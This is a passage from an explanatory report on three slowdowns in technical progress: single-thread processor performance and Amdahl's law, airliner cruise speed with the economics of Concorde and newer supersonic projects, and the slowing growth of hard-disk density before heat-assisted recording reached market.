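| The Shape of Code | 2006 suite, from 2007 | 13.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | 2015–2020 | 13% |
| The Shape of Code | 2017 suite, to 2025 | 10.5% |
| Hennessy and Patterson | last few years to 2018 | 3% |

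Hennessy and Patterson also give growth of 12% a year for the years between their 23% and 3% periods. Wang and colleagues estimate that the doubling of performance completed in October 2020 took 66 months, which works out to 13% a year, and that the doubling completed in March 2004 took 29 months.

Ekman and colleagues also report that clock frequency grew by 29% a year from 1996 to 2004. Dividing 1.41 by 1.29 leaves only about 9% a year for everything else, including compilers. If clock frequency had stopped growing and nothing else had changed, performance growth would have fallen to about 9% a year at once.

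Growth in single-thread performance fell only to about 21% at first, probably because designers were recovering the work per cycle they had given up for a faster clock. In slides from 2005, the computer architect Doug Burger noted that the average instruction was taking more cycles than before, partly because of deeper pipelines and slow memory. Once designers returned to shorter pipelines, processors did more work per cycle. Designers could make that switch only once, which may partly explain why growth later slowed again.

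### Why the measured rates disagree

Compilers are one reason the rates disagree. Danowitz and colleagues found that better compilers made a single SPEC program, libquantum, 18 times faster. The overall score for the 2006 integer suite is a geometric mean across 12 programs, so this gain alone raises it by about 27% (18^(1/12) is about 1.27), more than a year's growth at the time. SPEC left libquantum out of the 2017 suite.

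Some scores also include work by more than one core, because SPEC permits compilers to split certain loops across cores automatically. Manufacturers had turned this feature on in 99.93% of the single-program results that Wang and colleagues examined from the 2017 suite. Preshing left out the six test programs that seemed to benefit most, but reports that including them barely changes his conclusions.

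The effect of automatic parallelisation is hard to separate from that of newer processors. A regression by Wang and colleagues implies that computers with the feature switched on scored about nine times as high (e^2.2) as those with it off, but the regression doesn't control for date. Nearly all recent computers have the feature on, so much of the difference must come from their newer processors.

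Estimates of the slowdown also depend on which computers are included and which curve is fitted to their scores. A single new chip can raise the best score of the year sharply, while an average moves more slowly. Wang and colleagues fitted a smooth curve that can only bend gradually, so it can't show whether growth dropped abruptly in 2004. The Shape of Code finds growth of only about 26% a year in the 1990s, half the usual figure. Averaging doesn't easily explain such a large gap, because over many years the average computer should improve about as fast as the best one. The method of converting scores between suites may explain part of it.

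Still, every series that covers both periods shows much slower growth in the later one. The Shape of Code reports that the average computer became about ten times as fast in the twenty years to 2025. Growth of 50% a year would have made it more than 3,000 times as fast.

### Was 3% a year too low?

At the lowest rate, Hennessy and Patterson's 3% a year, processors would double in speed about every 20 years and would have become 27% faster between 2017 and 2025. At the 10.5% a year that The Shape of Code found, they became 2.2 times as fast over the same period.

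Automatic parallelisation could have inflated the 10.5% figure, since computers gained cores over these years. But for the true rate to be 3%, the extra cores would have to account for about 70% of the growth. That seems unlikely for a suite without libquantum, a benchmark that was unusually sensitive to the number of cores. The 3% figure was probably accurate for a few bad years but too low for the next decade.

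The newer evidence is mostly about servers, though. Of the 9,161 results in The Shape of Code's earlier analysis, fewer than 100 came from desktop and laptop lines such as Intel's Core and AMD's Ryzen, and none came from Apple. Computer Architecture Today, a blog by researchers in the field, describes the single-thread gains of Intel's and AMD's flagship chips over a decade as "only marginal" from one generation to the next. Marginal gains can still add up if generations are frequent. For example, a 10% gain every 18 months would be about 6.6% a year, which is between the two estimates.

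### Amdahl's law

Chipmakers used most of their additional transistors for more cores. In Wang and colleagues' data, the average computer tested had one core in the 1995 suite, 2.4 in the 2000 suite, 8.3 in 2006 and 16.5 in 2017. Average clock frequency rose by only 16% between the 2000 and 2017 suites.

Burger called the switch to multiple cores "passing the buck" to the programmer. Before it, software ran faster whenever its users bought a new computer. Afterward, programmers had to rewrite software to use several cores, which the National Research Council describes as fairly difficult even for very advanced programmers.

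Even a perfect rewrite has a limit. If a share P of a program's running time can be divided among N cores and the rest has to run in sequence, then by Amdahl's law

speedup = 1 / ((1 − P) + P/N)

A program might take 100 seconds on one core, including 90 seconds of work that programmers can split among many cores. On 16 cores, that work takes about 5.6 seconds and the rest still takes 10, so the program finishes in 15.6 seconds, 6.4 times as fast. Adding cores can't shorten the other 10 seconds, so it can never make the program more than ten times as fast.

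| Share of the program that can run in parallel | 4 cores | 16 cores | 64 cores | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 3.1 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 99% | 3.9 | 13.9 | 39.3 | 100 |

These figures are optimistic, because the formula ignores the time that cores spend exchanging data and waiting for one another.

Faster cores, unlike additional ones, speed up the sequential part of a program as well as the parallel part. For the 90% parallel program on 16 cores, doubling the number of cores to 32 increases performance by a further 22%, while doubling the speed of each core increases it by 100% if memory keeps up. Single-thread performance therefore still matters for programs that already use many cores.

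Amdahl's law matters less when the amount of work can grow. A web server can give each visitor's request to a different core, and because the requests are largely independent, 64 cores can handle many times as many visitors as one. Each visitor still waits about as long for an answer. Multicore chips were therefore a good substitute for a faster clock for increasing the total work done, but they did little for single-thread performance.

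### Software that still depends on one fast core

Programs in which each step needs the result of the previous one gain little or nothing from more cores. A simulation of a single molecule, for example, has to compute the molecule's position at one moment before it can compute its position at the next. Researchers can run many such simulations side by side, but that doesn't make one long simulation finish much sooner.

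Computer Architecture Today names finance and high-performance computing as fields where single-thread performance remains pivotal. Supercomputers have so many cores that even a small sequential part of a program can dominate the running time.

Ordinary desktop software may also depend on single-thread performance. The Shape of Code suggests that most programs probably still run on a single core, but says that this needs data. The Eclectic Light Company's *What changed CPU performance from the Macintosh 128K to the M3?* (2024) attributes many of the performance gains in Apple's computers since 2007 to additional cores, up to 28 in the 2019 Mac Pro, but notes a practical limit to how many get used.

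## Why do airliners cruise no faster than in the 1960s?

Airliners cruise no faster than in the 1960s because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, and supersonic airliners cost far more per passenger than slower ones. Supersonic airliners did reach the market, unlike superconducting processors, which never got past laboratory chips and small prototypes. Concorde carried paying passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, and no airline has flown supersonic since.

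### Cruise speed since the 1920s

AVweb's *Is Supersonic Just A Loser?* describes how quickly early airliners gained speed. The Douglas DC-3 doubled the cruise speed of the Ford Tri-Motor, and the piston airliners built after the Second World War almost doubled it again. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, added nearly 50% and passed 500 mph.

| Airliner | First service | Cruise speed (mph) |
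|---|---|---|
| Ford Tri-Motor | 1926 | about 100 |
| Douglas DC-3 | 1936 | about 200 |
| Last large piston airliners | 1950s | about 350 |
| de Havilland Comet | 1952 | about 500 |
| Boeing 707 | 1958 | up to 604 |
| Concorde | 1976 | about 1,320 |
| Subsonic airliners in 2009 | – | 552–587 |

MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn’t commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?*, answered by aeronautics professor Mark Drela, gives cruising speeds of 525 knots for the 707 and 480 to 510 knots for later airliners as of 2009, a drop of 3% to 9%.

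The drop may be smaller than that, because 525 knots was probably the 707's fastest cruise rather than its most economical. At 36,000 feet, where sound travels at about 574 knots, 525 knots would be Mach 0.91, or 91% of the local speed of sound. Today's fastest airliners cruise at about Mach 0.85. The safer conclusion is that cruise speed has not risen since the 707.

From the DC-3 to the 707, cruise speed grew about 5% a year. At that rate, airliners would now fly at about 18,000 mph, slightly faster than a satellite in low orbit. The trend had to end at some point, but no physical limit as basic as orbital speed required it to end at 600 mph.

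### The air-speed record

The air-speed record has also stalled, but it measures the fastest any one aircraft has flown over a short course, regardless of cost. An SR-71, an American spy plane, set the current record for a crewed jet in July 1976, at 2,193 mph, or about Mach 3.3.

People often say that this record marks the limit of ramjets, engines that have no compressor and rely on the aircraft's own speed to squeeze the incoming air. The SR-71's engines did have compressors. At high speed they sent part of the air around the later compressor stages and straight to the afterburner, which burns extra fuel in the exhaust, so they worked partly like ramjets. But the compressor still had to survive the heat. Air that an aircraft brings almost to rest warms up to about

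T × (1 + 0.2 × M²)

where T is the outside temperature in kelvin and M is the Mach number. At 217 kelvin (−56°C) and Mach 3.3, that comes to about 416°C, just below the 427°C limit at the SR-71's compressor inlet.

A pure ramjet has no compressor to protect. By 1960 the X-7, an unpiloted American test vehicle, had flown faster than Mach 4 on ramjet power. The SR-71's record therefore reflects the limit of one engine design. It has probably lasted because air forces had little use for a faster crewed aircraft once they had satellites and long-range missiles.

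### Drag near the speed of sound

Air speeds up as it flows over a wing, so when an airliner flies at Mach 0.85, some of the air above the wing is already supersonic. That air slows down through a shock wave, a sudden jump in pressure that wastes energy and can pull the airflow away from the wing. Flying a little faster makes the shock much stronger, so drag climbs steeply over a narrow range of speeds just below Mach 1.

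Designers can delay this by sweeping the wings back. Roughly, the wing responds only to the part of the airflow that crosses it at a right angle, and the Mach number of that part is the aircraft's Mach number times the cosine of the sweep angle. The 707's wings had 35 degrees of sweep, so at Mach 0.85 they behaved like straight wings at about Mach 0.70. The Boeing 777's wings have only 31.6 degrees. According to Drela, a slower aircraft can have less sweep, which makes it smaller, lighter and cheaper.

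Above Mach 1, shock waves form around the whole aircraft and carry energy away, which adds drag. Engineers measure the effect by the lift-to-drag ratio, the pounds of weight an aircraft can hold up per pound of drag. *The Supersonic Conundrum*, an essay on Concorde's engineering, puts the ratio at 19 for the Airbus A380 and below 11.5 for Concorde at its best subsonic cruising speed. The usual figure for Concorde at Mach 2 is about 7.

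According to the same essay, though, Concorde needed essentially the same thrust at Mach 1.2 as at Mach 2, because the shock waves weaken as they bend further back at higher speeds. If the engines burned the same fuel per hour at both speeds, Concorde would have used about 67% more fuel per mile at Mach 1.2. An airliner therefore gains little by flying just above the speed of sound.

### Why better engines favoured slower flight

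A jet engine pushes an aircraft forward by throwing air backward. The share of the jet's energy that goes into moving the aircraft is

2 / (1 + exhaust speed ÷ flight speed)

At a flight speed of 250 metres per second (m/s), about Mach 0.85, an engine with a 600 m/s exhaust turns 59% of the energy it gives the air into useful work. With a 350 m/s exhaust, the figure is 83%. But the engine with the slower exhaust speeds up the air by only 100 m/s instead of 350 m/s, so it has to move 3.5 times as much air for the same thrust.

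High-bypass engines do this with a large fan at the front. Their intakes are nearly 10 feet across, more than twice as wide as those of older engines, and the newest designs send up to 93% of the air around the turbine instead of through it. Drela says these engines are most efficient at lower speeds, so manufacturers favour somewhat slower aircraft.

A 350 m/s exhaust can't push an aircraft at Mach 2, because the aircraft is already moving faster than that, at about 590 m/s. A supersonic airliner needs a fast exhaust, which is also loud. Slower exhaust, the change that did most to make subsonic engines cheaper and quieter, was therefore of little use to Concorde, while its competitors' fuel burn per seat kept falling.

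### Fuel per seat for Concorde and a subsonic jet

The Breguet range equation gives the distance R that an aircraft can cruise on a given amount of fuel:

R = (V / c) × (L/D) × ln(W₀ / W₁)

V is the speed and L/D the lift-to-drag ratio. W₀ and W₁ are the aircraft's weights at the start and end of the cruise, so the difference between them is the fuel burned. The engine's fuel consumption, c, is the weight of fuel it burns in an hour for each pound of thrust. Rearranging the equation gives the share of the starting weight that an aircraft burns on a flight of length R:

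share burned = 1 − e^(−R × c / (V × L/D))

HAW Hamburg's *Data for some civil gas turbine engines* lists c as 1.190 for Concorde's Olympus engine at Mach 2 and 0.574 for the MD-90 airliner's V2528 engine at Mach 0.80. The table uses these figures for a flight of 3,000 nautical miles, about the distance from New York to London. The subsonic jet combines the MD-90's engine, the A380's lift-to-drag ratio and the Boeing 747's payload share.

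| | Subsonic jet | Concorde |
|---|---|---|
| Speed (knots) | 459 | 1,147 |
| Fuel per hour per pound of thrust (lb) | 0.574 | 1.190 |
| Lift-to-drag ratio | 19 | 7.1 |
| Passengers and cargo as a share of take-off weight | 20% | 6% |
| Share of take-off weight burned | 18% | 35% |
| Fuel per pound of payload (lb) | 0.9 | 5.9 |

If a passenger with luggage weighs 220 pounds, the subsonic jet burns about 200 pounds of fuel per passenger and Concorde about 1,300, or 6.6 times as much. The estimate leaves out take-off, climb and reserve fuel. It also somewhat favors the subsonic jet, because the A380 and the V2528 are newer than Concorde.

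For the same thrust, Concorde's engines used about 17% less fuel per mile than a subsonic airliner's. They burned twice as much per hour, but the aircraft covered 2.5 times the distance in that time. Concorde still used far more fuel per mile for each pound of payload, because it needed 2.7 times as much thrust to hold up each pound of aircraft and had more than three times as much aircraft weight for each pound of payload. Leeham News' *Bjorn's Corner* puts modern turbofans below 0.55 pounds of fuel per hour for each pound of thrust, so newer engines have widened the gap.

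The low payload share also left little room for error. With 2% less range, Concorde could not have crossed the Atlantic. *Concorde An Engineering Failure* notes that flights from Washington had to carry fewer passengers.

### How the faster airliners fared

Air forces had supersonic flight long before airlines did. The B-58, the first bomber capable of Mach 2, flew in 1956. But as late as 1963 no aircraft had spent more than an hour at that speed, and a military jet had to last only about 6,000 flying hours, compared with at least 30,000 for an airliner.

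A British government committee recommended a supersonic airliner in 1959 and set its top speed at about Mach 2 so that engineers could build it from ordinary aluminium alloys. By the heating formula above, air brought to rest by the aircraft reaches about 118°C at Mach 2 and 335°C at Mach 3, and an aircraft needs titanium at the higher temperature. Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build the airliner together, under a treaty that neither could leave without risking heavy damages. By 1973 the cost had grown to about five times the first estimate.

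Airlines at one point held options on more than 100 Concordes, but nearly all withdrew. Only 14 entered service, all with British Airways and Air France, which their governments owned. A Concorde cost about twice as much as a 747 to buy and operate and had about a quarter of the seats, which implies about eight times the cost per seat.

The Soviet Tu-144 flew first, in December 1968, but was even less successful. Unlike Concorde, it had to run its afterburners throughout supersonic flight, which limited its initial range to about 1,600 miles. The cabin was so loud that passengers passed notes to each other. Aeroflot, the Soviet airline, carried passengers on it for less than a year, ending in June 1978.

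The American competitor, the Boeing 2707, never got past a wooden mock-up. Boeing won the government's design competition in 1966 with a design whose wings swung outward for take-off and back for supersonic flight. The mechanism made the aircraft too heavy to cross the Atlantic, and in 1968 Boeing replaced it with a fixed wing. A stricter noise requirement the next year added more weight, and Boeing came to expect the aircraft to cost twice as much as a 747 and carry two-thirds as many passengers. Congress ended funding in 1971, after the programme had spent more than $800 million.

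In 2001 Boeing proposed a much smaller increase in speed. Its Sonic Cruiser would have flown at Mach 0.95 to 0.98, just below the speed of sound, and saved less than an hour between New York and London. Airlines preferred lower costs to higher speed, especially after air travel fell following the September 11 attacks. Boeing dropped the project in December 2002 and used much of its technology in the 787, which cruises at Mach 0.85 and burns about 20% less fuel than the aircraft it replaced.

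### What an hour saved cost a passenger

By the end, a Concorde round trip across the Atlantic cost up to $12,000, or about $15,000 in 2015 money, according to AVweb. A cheap subsonic round trip cost roughly $1,200. New Atlas' *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (2026) gives the flight from New York to London as just under 3.5 hours on Concorde and around 7 on today's airliners, so a round trip saved about 7 hours. Each of those hours therefore cost

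($15,000 − $1,200) / 7 ≈ $2,000.

Someone who works 2,000 hours a year would have to earn about $4 million a year for an hour to be worth $2,000. But most Concorde passengers would otherwise have bought an expensive subsonic seat. If that seat cost $7,500, the extra fare for Concorde was about $1,070 per hour saved, still more than most business travellers' employers would pay.

Fuel accounts for only a small part of this price. Concorde burned about 1,100 pounds (165 gallons) more fuel per passenger each way than the subsonic jet in the table. At $3 a gallon, the extra fuel would cost roughly $140 for each hour saved. Even if the true figure is twice that, most of the fare went to things other than fuel.

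Part of the Concorde fare paid for idle aircraft. British Airways had expected to fly each Concorde 7.5 hours a day but managed only 2.6 in the early years. Each aircraft also needed about twice as much maintenance as an ordinary airliner and flew with more empty seats. AVweb adds that the airlines set fares by what they thought the time saved was worth to passengers, so the fare also overstates the cost of providing the service.

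### Was it the ban or the cost?

In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over its territory, and many other countries did the same. Supporters of supersonic travel often blame the ban for the stall. In *Why hasn’t airline travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?*, Boom Supersonic, which is developing a supersonic airliner and would benefit from repeal, argues first that Cold War governments chose the wrong aircraft, with too many seats to fill at the fares they had to charge. It argues second that the ban then prevented anyone from starting again with small business jets, which fly 75% of their miles over land.

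Boom also suspects that the ban was meant to protect American manufacturers from Concorde, since a rule about noise would have limited noise rather than speed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, explains the ban differently in *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). Researchers in 1973 could not identify an acceptable level of sonic boom, and the technology for monitoring booms was too limited to enforce one. There was also public opposition. When the government tested booms over Oklahoma City in 1964, 27% of residents said they could not accept them regularly. Protectionism may have played some part, but the American supersonic project had lost its funding two years before the ban.

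Drela partly agrees with each side. He says fuel economy is the main reason ordinary airliners don't fly faster, but calls the sonic boom "pretty much a show-stopper" for supersonic ones.

Concorde's record over the ocean, where airlines could fly supersonic, is the best evidence on how much the ban mattered. Both airlines lost money on Concorde in nearly every one of their first five years, and only the London to New York route made a profit. British Airways later made its Concorde operation profitable by cutting almost every other route and raising fares, but the accounts left out the cost of developing and buying the aircraft. Supersonic flight could therefore roughly cover its running costs on one of the world's busiest routes for wealthy travellers, where the ban hardly mattered.

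This evidence isn't conclusive, however. Without the ban on overland supersonic flight, manufacturers might have sold more aircraft, which would have spread development and maintenance costs and perhaps paid for an improved model. The ban and the oil crisis also came in the same year, so it is hard to say which drove customers away. But even after overland flight began to look unlikely, Concorde's British manufacturer forecast sales of 200 to 250. Ocean routes alone seemed to offer a substantial market until fuel prices rose and the 747 made ordinary tickets cheaper.

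In the 1990s NASA and several manufacturers studied a 300-seat airliner that would fly at Mach 2.4, assuming from the start that it would be supersonic only over water. They ended the work in 1999 because the aircraft could not match subsonic jets' cost per seat or meet the airport noise limits they expected to be in force when it was ready. Noise limits had tightened as subsonic engines became quieter.

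For large airliners, high costs were enough to cause the stall, and the ban further weakened an already weak business. Boom's argument about business jets is more plausible, because their buyers care less about fuel and Concorde's record is weak evidence about that market. But the argument is mostly untested, since no company has yet sold a supersonic business jet. Aerion, which had promised deliveries by 2020, closed in 2021 without building one.

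Boom claims there is a market for more than 1,000 small supersonic airliners even with the ban in place. If that is right, the ban can't be the main reason airlines don't have them. Boom's explanation is that the necessary materials, aerodynamics and engines have only recently become good enough.

### The ban and new aircraft in 2026

In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban. The order set a deadline of 3 December 2025, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), but the FAA did not publish its proposal until July 2026. Under the proposed rule, an aircraft could fly supersonic over land if its boom raised the air pressure at the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot, compared with around 2 for Concorde. The ban stays in place until the FAA issues a final rule. A bill on overland supersonic flight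 was also awaiting action in the Senate in July, according to DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight* (2026).

An aircraft can meet the proposed limit by flying only slightly faster than sound. Sound travels at about 661 knots in the warm air near the ground and 574 knots in the cold air at cruising height. If the aircraft flies slower than the speed of sound at the ground, its shock waves bend upward before reaching it. In still air under standard conditions, this works up to about Mach 1.15 (661 ÷ 574), though the maximum varies with wind and temperature. Boom demonstrated the technique in February 2025 with its XB-1 test aircraft.

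Mach 1.15 is about 35% faster than today's airliners, but it is an inefficient speed for a supersonic aircraft because drag is already high. The FAA has not yet set take-off and landing noise limits for new supersonic airliners, and it doesn't expect the proposed rule alone to lead anyone to apply for certification. The international standard for quieter booms will not be ready before 2031.

NASA's X-59 is designed to soften the boom at higher speeds. Its long nose spreads out the shock waves so that they don't merge into a loud bang. The aircraft first flew in October 2025 and reached about Mach 1.1 in June 2026, as AVweb's *NASA X-59 Makes First Supersonic Flight* reports, but the booms of an accompanying fighter masked its sound. By September it had reached Mach 1.53, according to El Cronista's *NASA’s experimental X-59 aircraft has flown faster than the speed of sound* (2026). NASA still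 has to measure the noise on the ground and then fly over towns to find out whether residents will accept it. The FAA's proposal would not allow such flights as a regular service if the softened boom exceeded 0.11 pounds per square foot. A quieter boom would open more routes but would not reduce fuel use.

Boom's planned airliner, Overture, would carry 60 to 80 passengers at Mach 1.7. The company has 130 orders and pre-orders and promises fares comparable to today's business class. If it keeps that promise, business-class passengers would save hours for almost no extra money. But fares depend on how much fuel the engine burns, and Boom has not yet built a complete engine. It decided in 2022 to develop its own after Rolls-Royce left the project and the other large engine makers weren't interested.

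Boom first ran a prototype of the engine's core on 21 November 2026. It plans to sell power turbines with the same core for AI data centres, partly to pay for the airliner, but the first customer's $1.25 billion order fell through in September. New Atlas reports that Boom expects to test the complete engine around mid-2027. The company had aimed to have Overture ready in 2029, but its founder, Blake Scholl, now says it "might be a year or two later than we hoped."

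## Why did hard-disk density growth slow before heat-assisted recording arrived?

Hard-disk density growth slowed because the magnetic grains that hold the data had become almost too small to stay magnetised. Heat-assisted recording, which gets around this limit, reached volume production about 14 years later than planned. Areal density, the number of bits on each square inch of disk surface, grew by 8.5% a year from 2012 to 2025, after growing several times as fast for two decades.

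Heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) uses a laser to briefly heat each spot on the disk while writing to it. Seagate, which did the most to develop it, now ships HAMR drives in volume, and its two remaining competitors plan to follow. HAMR is therefore a late substitute rather than a failed one like Concorde, though density is still growing more slowly than before 2012.

### The limit on grain size

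A disk stores data in a magnetic film of tiny grains, each of which acts as a single magnet pointing up or down. To write a bit, a small electromagnet called the write head passes over a patch of grains and points them the same way. A read head later senses their direction. Each bit needs several grains because grains are irregular and give the patch ragged edges, which matter less when the patch contains more grains.

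At one terabit (a trillion bits) per square inch, a bit measures 51 by 13 nanometres, according to a Seagate presentation, Trantham's *Mass Capacity Storage in an AI Era* (2026). If the grains sit 8 nanometres apart, about ten fit in each bit. At three terabits per square inch, a bit measures 21 by 10 nanometres and holds about three grains at the same spacing. To keep ten grains in each bit, engineers would have to reduce the spacing to about 4.5 nanometres.

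Smaller grains are less stable. Flipping a grain takes an energy of K × V, where V is the grain's volume and K, the anisotropy, measures how strongly the material holds its direction. Heat supplies random energy of about kT, Boltzmann's constant times the absolute temperature. The average time before heat flips a grain is roughly

t = 1 nanosecond × e^(KV/kT)

Designers want KV to be about 60 times kT. Suppose they start there and halve the grain's diameter without changing the material:

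| Grain | KV/kT | Average time before it flips |
|---|---|---|
| Original size | 60 | 3.6 billion years |
| Half the diameter, same height | 15 | 3 milliseconds |
| Half the diameter and half the height | 7.5 | 2 microseconds |

A product that lasts five or ten years needs a target of billions of years because grains vary in size. A grain with two-thirds of the intended volume has a ratio of only 40 and flips after about seven years on average. The magnetic fields of neighbouring grains can lower the barrier further.

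Designers can compensate for smaller grains by using a material with a higher K. Iron-platinum has a K of up to about 7 million joules per cubic metre, perhaps 20 times that of the cobalt alloys in ordinary disks. At room temperature, an iron-platinum cube 3.3 nanometres across would reach the ratio of 60.

The field a head needs to write on such a material rises roughly in proportion to K, so a grain with half the diameter and four times the K needs about four times the field. The strongest alloys available for write heads reach about 2.4 tesla, and heads already use them. Grains can therefore be any two of small, stable and writable with an ordinary head, but not all three.

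### How fast density grew

Hard disks had gone through several successful changes of technology before heat-assisted recording. In 1991 IBM introduced magnetoresistive read heads, whose electrical resistance changes in a magnetic field. They could detect the weaker signals of smaller bits. A more sensitive version followed in 1997, and for a few years density roughly doubled every year.

In 2005 Toshiba shipped the first drive with perpendicular recording, in which the grains are magnetized up or down instead of along the track. Perpendicular grains can be narrow and still have enough volume because they can be tall. A soft magnetic layer under the film also strengthens the field the head can apply.

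The best drives of 1991 stored about 0.1 gigabits per square inch, and Toshiba's 2005 drive stored 133. The best figures for later years come from IBM's storage researchers, who track the highest density of any disk on sale. *Data Storage Trends* (Lauhoff and Shahidi, 2026) puts it at about 2,130 gigabits per square inch in 2025, and working backward at the paper's growth rate gives about 740 in 2012.

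| Period | Best density on sale at the end (gigabits per square inch) | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–2005 | 133 | about 65% |
| 2005–2012 | about 740 | about 28% |
| 2012–2025 | about 2,130 | 8.5% |

If density had grown 28% a year, it would have reached about 18,000 gigabits per square inch in 2025, more than eight times the actual figure. The last period is a borderline stall. Its growth rate was about an eighth of the rate in the 1990s and early 2000s, but almost a third of the rate in the period just before it. It also includes the first HAMR drives, so density probably grew even more slowly with ordinary recording alone.

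The industry did not predict the slowdown. *Technology Roadmap Comparisons for TAPE, HDD, and NAND Flash* (Fontana, Decad and Hetzler, 2012) still used 40% a year as its business-as-usual rate of density growth. Two years later, an industry consortium forecast growth of 30% a year up to 2025, when disks would store 10 terabits per square inch and the largest drives would hold 100 terabytes (TB), according to AIwire's *Storage Roadmap Sees 100 TB Drives by ’25* (2014). Actual density in 2025 was about a fifth of the forecast density.

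### How heat-assisted recording works

Magnetic anisotropy (K), which keeps a material's grains from flipping, falls as the material gets hotter. A heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) drive stores data in a material too stable to write at room temperature, and heats each spot just before writing so that the head can flip the grains. The grains become stable again as the spot cools. Heise's *Seagate Mozaic 4+* gives the temperature as more than 400°C, and TechSpot's *Seagate is now shipping HAMR disk drives holding up to 44TB* gives the heating time as less than a nanosecond.

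Magneto-optical discs, such as Sony's MiniDisc of 1992, already used a laser to heat a magnetic film while writing to it. But a lens can't focus light to a spot much smaller than half its wavelength, or about 400 nanometres for the lasers used in HAMR. At one terabit per square inch, a track is 51 nanometres wide, so a 400-nanometre spot would heat about eight tracks at once.

Heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) heads contain a near-field transducer, a metal antenna, usually made mostly of gold, that concentrates laser light into a spot tens of nanometres across. The light stays this concentrated only within a few nanometres of the antenna, so the head has to fly extremely close to the disk. The antenna also absorbs some of the light and gets hot, and gold is soft enough to deform when it stays hot for long. Engineers also had to attach a laser to every head without making the head too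 heavy or expensive.

Head lifetime was a particularly hard problem because data centres need very reliable drives. Toshiba rates its latest data-centre drive, which has 11 disks and presumably 22 heads (one for each side), at a failure rate of 0.35% a year. At that rate, no more than about one head in 6,000 could fail each year, even if nothing else broke. A HAMR drive has to meet a similar standard with heads that contain a laser and a hot antenna.

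The disk also needed new materials. Iron-platinum has its high K only if its atoms are arranged in alternating layers, so manufacturers have to deposit the film at high temperature, usually on glass because aluminium disks can't withstand the heat. The lubricant on the surface has to survive repeated heating too. According to Trantham, very small grains lose some of their magnetisation and anisotropy and vary more in the temperature at which they become writable, and these problems get worse as the grains shrink.

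### Missed launch dates

Seagate issued its first big press release about HAMR in 2002, according to an article quoted by DSHR (2020), a blog on digital storage. In 2012 the company demonstrated a density of one terabit per square inch in the laboratory, but it kept postponing the launch. The early launch dates in the table below come from DSHR's *HAMR-ing Home My Point* (2019), *Will HAMR Happen?* (2017) and a 2018 post on the same blog. The later dates come from Slashdot's *Seagate Says 20 TB HAMR Drives Will Arrive in December*, AnandTech's *Seagate Confirms 30TB+ HAMR HDDs in Q3* and Shilov's *Seagate's HAMR Update* (2023).

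| Date of Seagate's statement | What it planned |
|---|---|
| 2009 | HAMR drives in 2010 |
| 2016 | A 16 TB drive in 2018 |
| 2018 | Drives of more than 20 TB in 2020 |
| October 2020 | A 20 TB drive that December |
| January 2023 | Drives of more than 30 TB in the third quarter |
| Late 2023 | Mass production of a 32 TB drive in early 2024 |

Seagate supplied some 20 TB HAMR drives after the 2020 announcement, but only inside its own storage systems or to selected customers. Tom's Hardware pointed out that they were barely denser than ordinary drives. Ordinary recording had kept improving slowly, so a HAMR drive that would have been impressive in 2012 offered buyers little advantage by 2020.

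In January 2024 Seagate launched its Mozaic 3+ drives, which hold more than 3 TB per disk, and said they were "shipping in volume this quarter" (TechPowerUp). A year later, DSHR (2025) quoted a report that the drives had first gone to a few customers in small quantities and were only then nearing general release. In March 2026 Trantham spoke of "more than 15 months" of volume shipments, which suggests they began around the end of 2024, about 14 years after the date on the 2009 roadmap and 22 years after the first press release.

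Laboratory records were a poor guide to when buyers would get a given density. In early 2019, Seagate's chief executive announced a laboratory disk holding 3 TB, five years before the company launched one. He announced a 5 TB disk in January 2023, and Seagate now plans to produce drives with such disks in 2028.

### What manufacturers did in the meantime

Disk makers first increased the capacity of each drive without increasing density. They filled drives with helium, which causes less turbulence than air, so that thinner disks could spin closer together. Drives for data centres went from about five disks to ten or eleven. At constant density, this roughly doubles capacity, but makers can add disks only until a standard case is full.

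Shingled recording increases density by letting each new track overlap part of the last one, like roof tiles. This works because a write head makes a wider track than a read head needs. But rewriting one track damages the next, so the drive has to rewrite a whole group of tracks to change a small piece of data. Western Digital gets about 20% more capacity this way, according to MarketBeat's *Western Digital Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*. This one-time gain equals a little over two years of density growth at 8.5% a year.

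Microwave-assisted recording was the main rival to HAMR. A tiny oscillator in the head produces a high-frequency magnetic field that makes the grains wobble, so that a weaker field can flip them without heat. In 2017 The Register reported that Western Digital had given up on HAMR in favour of microwaves, and the company expected a first product in 2019. It had not shipped one by mid-2020. Instead it offered energy-assisted perpendicular recording (ePMR), a smaller change to the existing head that sends an electric current through it to make writing more consistent. Toshiba brought a form of microwave assistance to market, and Western Digital later returned to HAMR.

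Patterned media would have removed the need for several grains per bit. A manufacturer would etch the film into separate islands and store one bit on each. An island can be as large as ten grains together, so it is much more stable. But at one terabit per square inch the islands would have to sit about 25 nanometres apart, and at three terabits about 15. Fontana and colleagues warned in 2012 that this was nearing the limits of lithography, the process that prints patterns on chips. Disks also have to be far cheaper per square inch than chips. DSHR noted in 2018 that patterned media had been five years away in 2010 and were still five years away. Trantham still lists a cheap manufacturing process as not yet invented.

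These alternatives may have reduced the pressure to finish HAMR. A company that could sell a larger drive by adding a disk had less reason to risk an unreliable new head. Western Digital reached 40 TB in 2026 using ordinary recording with shingling, only about 9% less than Seagate's largest HAMR drive.

### Floods, mergers and flash memory

In late 2011, floods in Thailand shut down factories that made a large share of the world's disk drives and components, and prices jumped. According to DSHR (2013), many people expected the industry to return quickly to its historical improvement of 30–40% a year. By 2013, Seagate and Western Digital predicted only about 20% a year, and the actual rate turned out to be far lower.

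The floods can't explain why density grew slowly for the next 13 years. They don't seem to have left Seagate short of money for research either. In 2012 the company made a profit of $2.9 billion on revenue of $14.9 billion (Mellor, 2026, *Seagate HAMRing customers*), a better margin than in most later years.

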